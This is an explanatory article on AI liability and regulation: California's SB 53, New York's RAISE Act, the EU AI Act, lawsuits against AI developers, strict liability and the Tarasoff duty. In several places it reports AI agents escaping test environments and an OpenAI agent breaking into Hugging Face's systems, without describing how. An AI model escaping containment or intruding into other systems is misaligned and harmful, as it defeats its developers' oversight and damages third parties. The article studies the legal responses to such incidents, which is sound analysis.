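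Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel for raising concerns but judged the law inadequate overall. One problem is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

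Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must tell each employee who makes a report what they have done about it every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This could matter under Delaware company law, which rarely holds directors liable for accepting a danger that no statute regulates. Once a company is legally required to follow its own framework, a report that it is not doing so is a warning of a legal breach, and directors who knowingly ignore it have a weaker defense against liability.

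### New York and the question of a federal override

According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to align it more closely with California's SB 53, and both laws require large developers to publish frameworks dealing with catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a law on the same themes.

The main difference is the deadline for disclosing an incident, which will be 72 hours in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the Act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the insurance publisher IRMI says victims cannot sue under it. The table compares both laws with the European Union's AI Act.

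| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required for serious incidents |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

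A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under European law, but at most $1 million for one violation in California or New York. A $1 million fine is too small to influence a decision to delay a valuable model, so the American laws depend more on publicity and on the evidence they produce for other lawsuits.

No federal statute yet overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's attempts to override them by other means. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some of them conflict with federal regulation.

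The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But in November one of the sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

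A Senate draft would override state laws but give the public more protection in return. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill's negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care would add a standard that SB 53 lacks, one that a company could fail to meet even if it kept all its promises.

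### The European Union's rules

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce the risks connected with developing their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

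The Commission may soon use these powers. It asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their models' break-ins in October and received their replies on 24 November. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though it could wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

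The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research done before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Act would not require a developer to test carefully until a model had already escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the break-ins show the companies had not properly assessed the risks of their internal research. That would make developers responsible for assessing risks while harm can still be prevented, although a court may find that the exemption rules this argument out.

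### When a company's own warning becomes evidence

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any model more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The nonprofits say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers.

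Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". The complaint also cites a filing with the US securities regulator. According to Athrappully, Anthropic said in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

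Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He pointed out in his complaint that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

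A public warning is good evidence that a company had imagined a kind of harm. It proves more if it pointed to a precaution that the company then omitted. Someone who warns of cyberattacks by AI has an obvious reason to isolate and monitor models that are practising them, so OpenAI's warnings strongly support Bonta's claim that the company should have foreseen the attack. A warning of "civilization destruction" does not point to any particular precaution short of stopping. The nonprofits are using the least specific warnings to seek the most burdensome remedy, and a judge would also have to decide what counts as a more capable model. The recent break-ins help their case, but those incidents are mostly reasons to improve testing.

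A company can also deserve credit for a warning. An executive who gives the public an honest estimate of a danger lets other people prepare for it. If lawyers can then use that estimate to shut the company down, its competitors may decide to say nothing, much as experts are already reluctant to warn of unlikely harms under their own names.

That danger is real but limited. A court could still count scientists' published warnings against a developer that kept quiet, as in the New York case about the plain-glass shower door. Companies also have to disclose serious risks to their investors, and SB 53 forbids them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Courts can reduce the remaining incentive to stay silent by treating a company's warning as proof of what it foresaw, and judging whether the company was careless by what it did next. A company that warned of a danger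 and took sensible precautions should then be better off than one that did neither.

### Paying without proof of fault

Under negligence law, victims have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when few people outside the companies understand the technology. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm however careful it had been. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a proposal published by the Future of Life Institute in July, would apply strict liability to developers of the most powerful systems if they cause a catastrophe. Tsalidis points out that the law already treats other ultrahazardous activities this way.

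The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a new model. It has taken every reasonable precaution, but the model still has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost other people $50 billion, so their expected loss is $500 million.

| Rule | Most the developer could pay | Expected payment | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
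| Negligence | $50 billion | None, because it was careful | Yes |
| Strict liability | $50 billion | $500 million | No |
| Strict liability | $20 billion | $200 million | Yes |

Strict liability makes the developer consider whether to build the model at all, as well as how carefully to build it. It also removes most of the legal penalty for admitting that the developer foresaw a harm, because the developer must pay either way. For the same reason, the developer gains nothing by avoiding a study that might reveal a danger.

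The last row shows the proposal's main weakness, which negligence law shares. Tsalidis argues that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb, but a developer could not absorb it either. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, but that would help little if Anthropic is right about the limits of the insurance industry. Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile development. If the model in the example would bring the public another $400 million in benefits that the developer could not charge for, it would be worth building overall, but a developer able to pay for all the damage would choose not to build it.

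The proposal applies only after a catastrophe, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It is therefore best used to supplement rules that require testing and reporting beforehand.

### Threats from users and the Tarasoff duty

Sometimes the warning comes from a customer. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states now impose such a duty and another 17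 permit therapists to warn.

Lior proposes a narrow version for AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations with ChatGPT. Staff discussed telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting that left nine people dead, including the shooter. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

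The case resembles *Tarasoff* because software had flagged the conversations and people had reviewed them. But a therapist has a limited number of patients, while a chatbot has millions of users, many of whom say violent things they do not mean. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users would be dangerous. Reporting every flagged user would overwhelm the police and expose many private conversations. The company must therefore have someone trained to judge threats investigate first, and report the user when the evidence is specific enough. Lior adds that too broad a duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness.

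The *Tarasoff* duty is a poor fit for a catastrophe that threatens everyone. A warning would have let Tatiana Tarasoff hide or ask for protection, but people can do very little if told that an AI system might one day endanger them all. The duty is also an exception to the usual rule that people are not responsible for someone else's crimes, justified by the therapist's relationship with the patient. A developer is responsible for its own model without any such exception. If the model is dangerous, the developer's main duty is to make it safe or not to run it.

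A model that attacks a particular target falls between these cases. A developer that learns its agents are inside another company's systems should warn that company immediately, because the victim is identifiable and can shut the agents out. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face, so a duty to warn would have done little good without a duty to monitor.

### What states have promised one another

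A state can regulate only the developers within its reach, but a catastrophe could cross borders. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A secretary-general has no power to make governments negotiate such a framework or accept the result.

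Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

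Sharing alerts could prevent harm. United Airlines' 1974 warning about the approach to Dulles Airport might have done so if it had reached TWA. An AI company that learns how a model escaped its test environment has similar information to pass on. However, the Paris Call sets no deadline for sharing it and no common limit on risk, so a signatory could take six months to report an escape without missing a deadline, and one that received an alert could carry on with the same tests.

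International law may already require more of states than either document does. A government could argue that the duty of due diligence in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion also applies to dangerous AI developed in another state, but the opinion concerns greenhouse gases and is not binding. A treaty could settle this by stating who must send an alert, who must receive it and how soon, as New York's 72-hour rule will do for developers from January.
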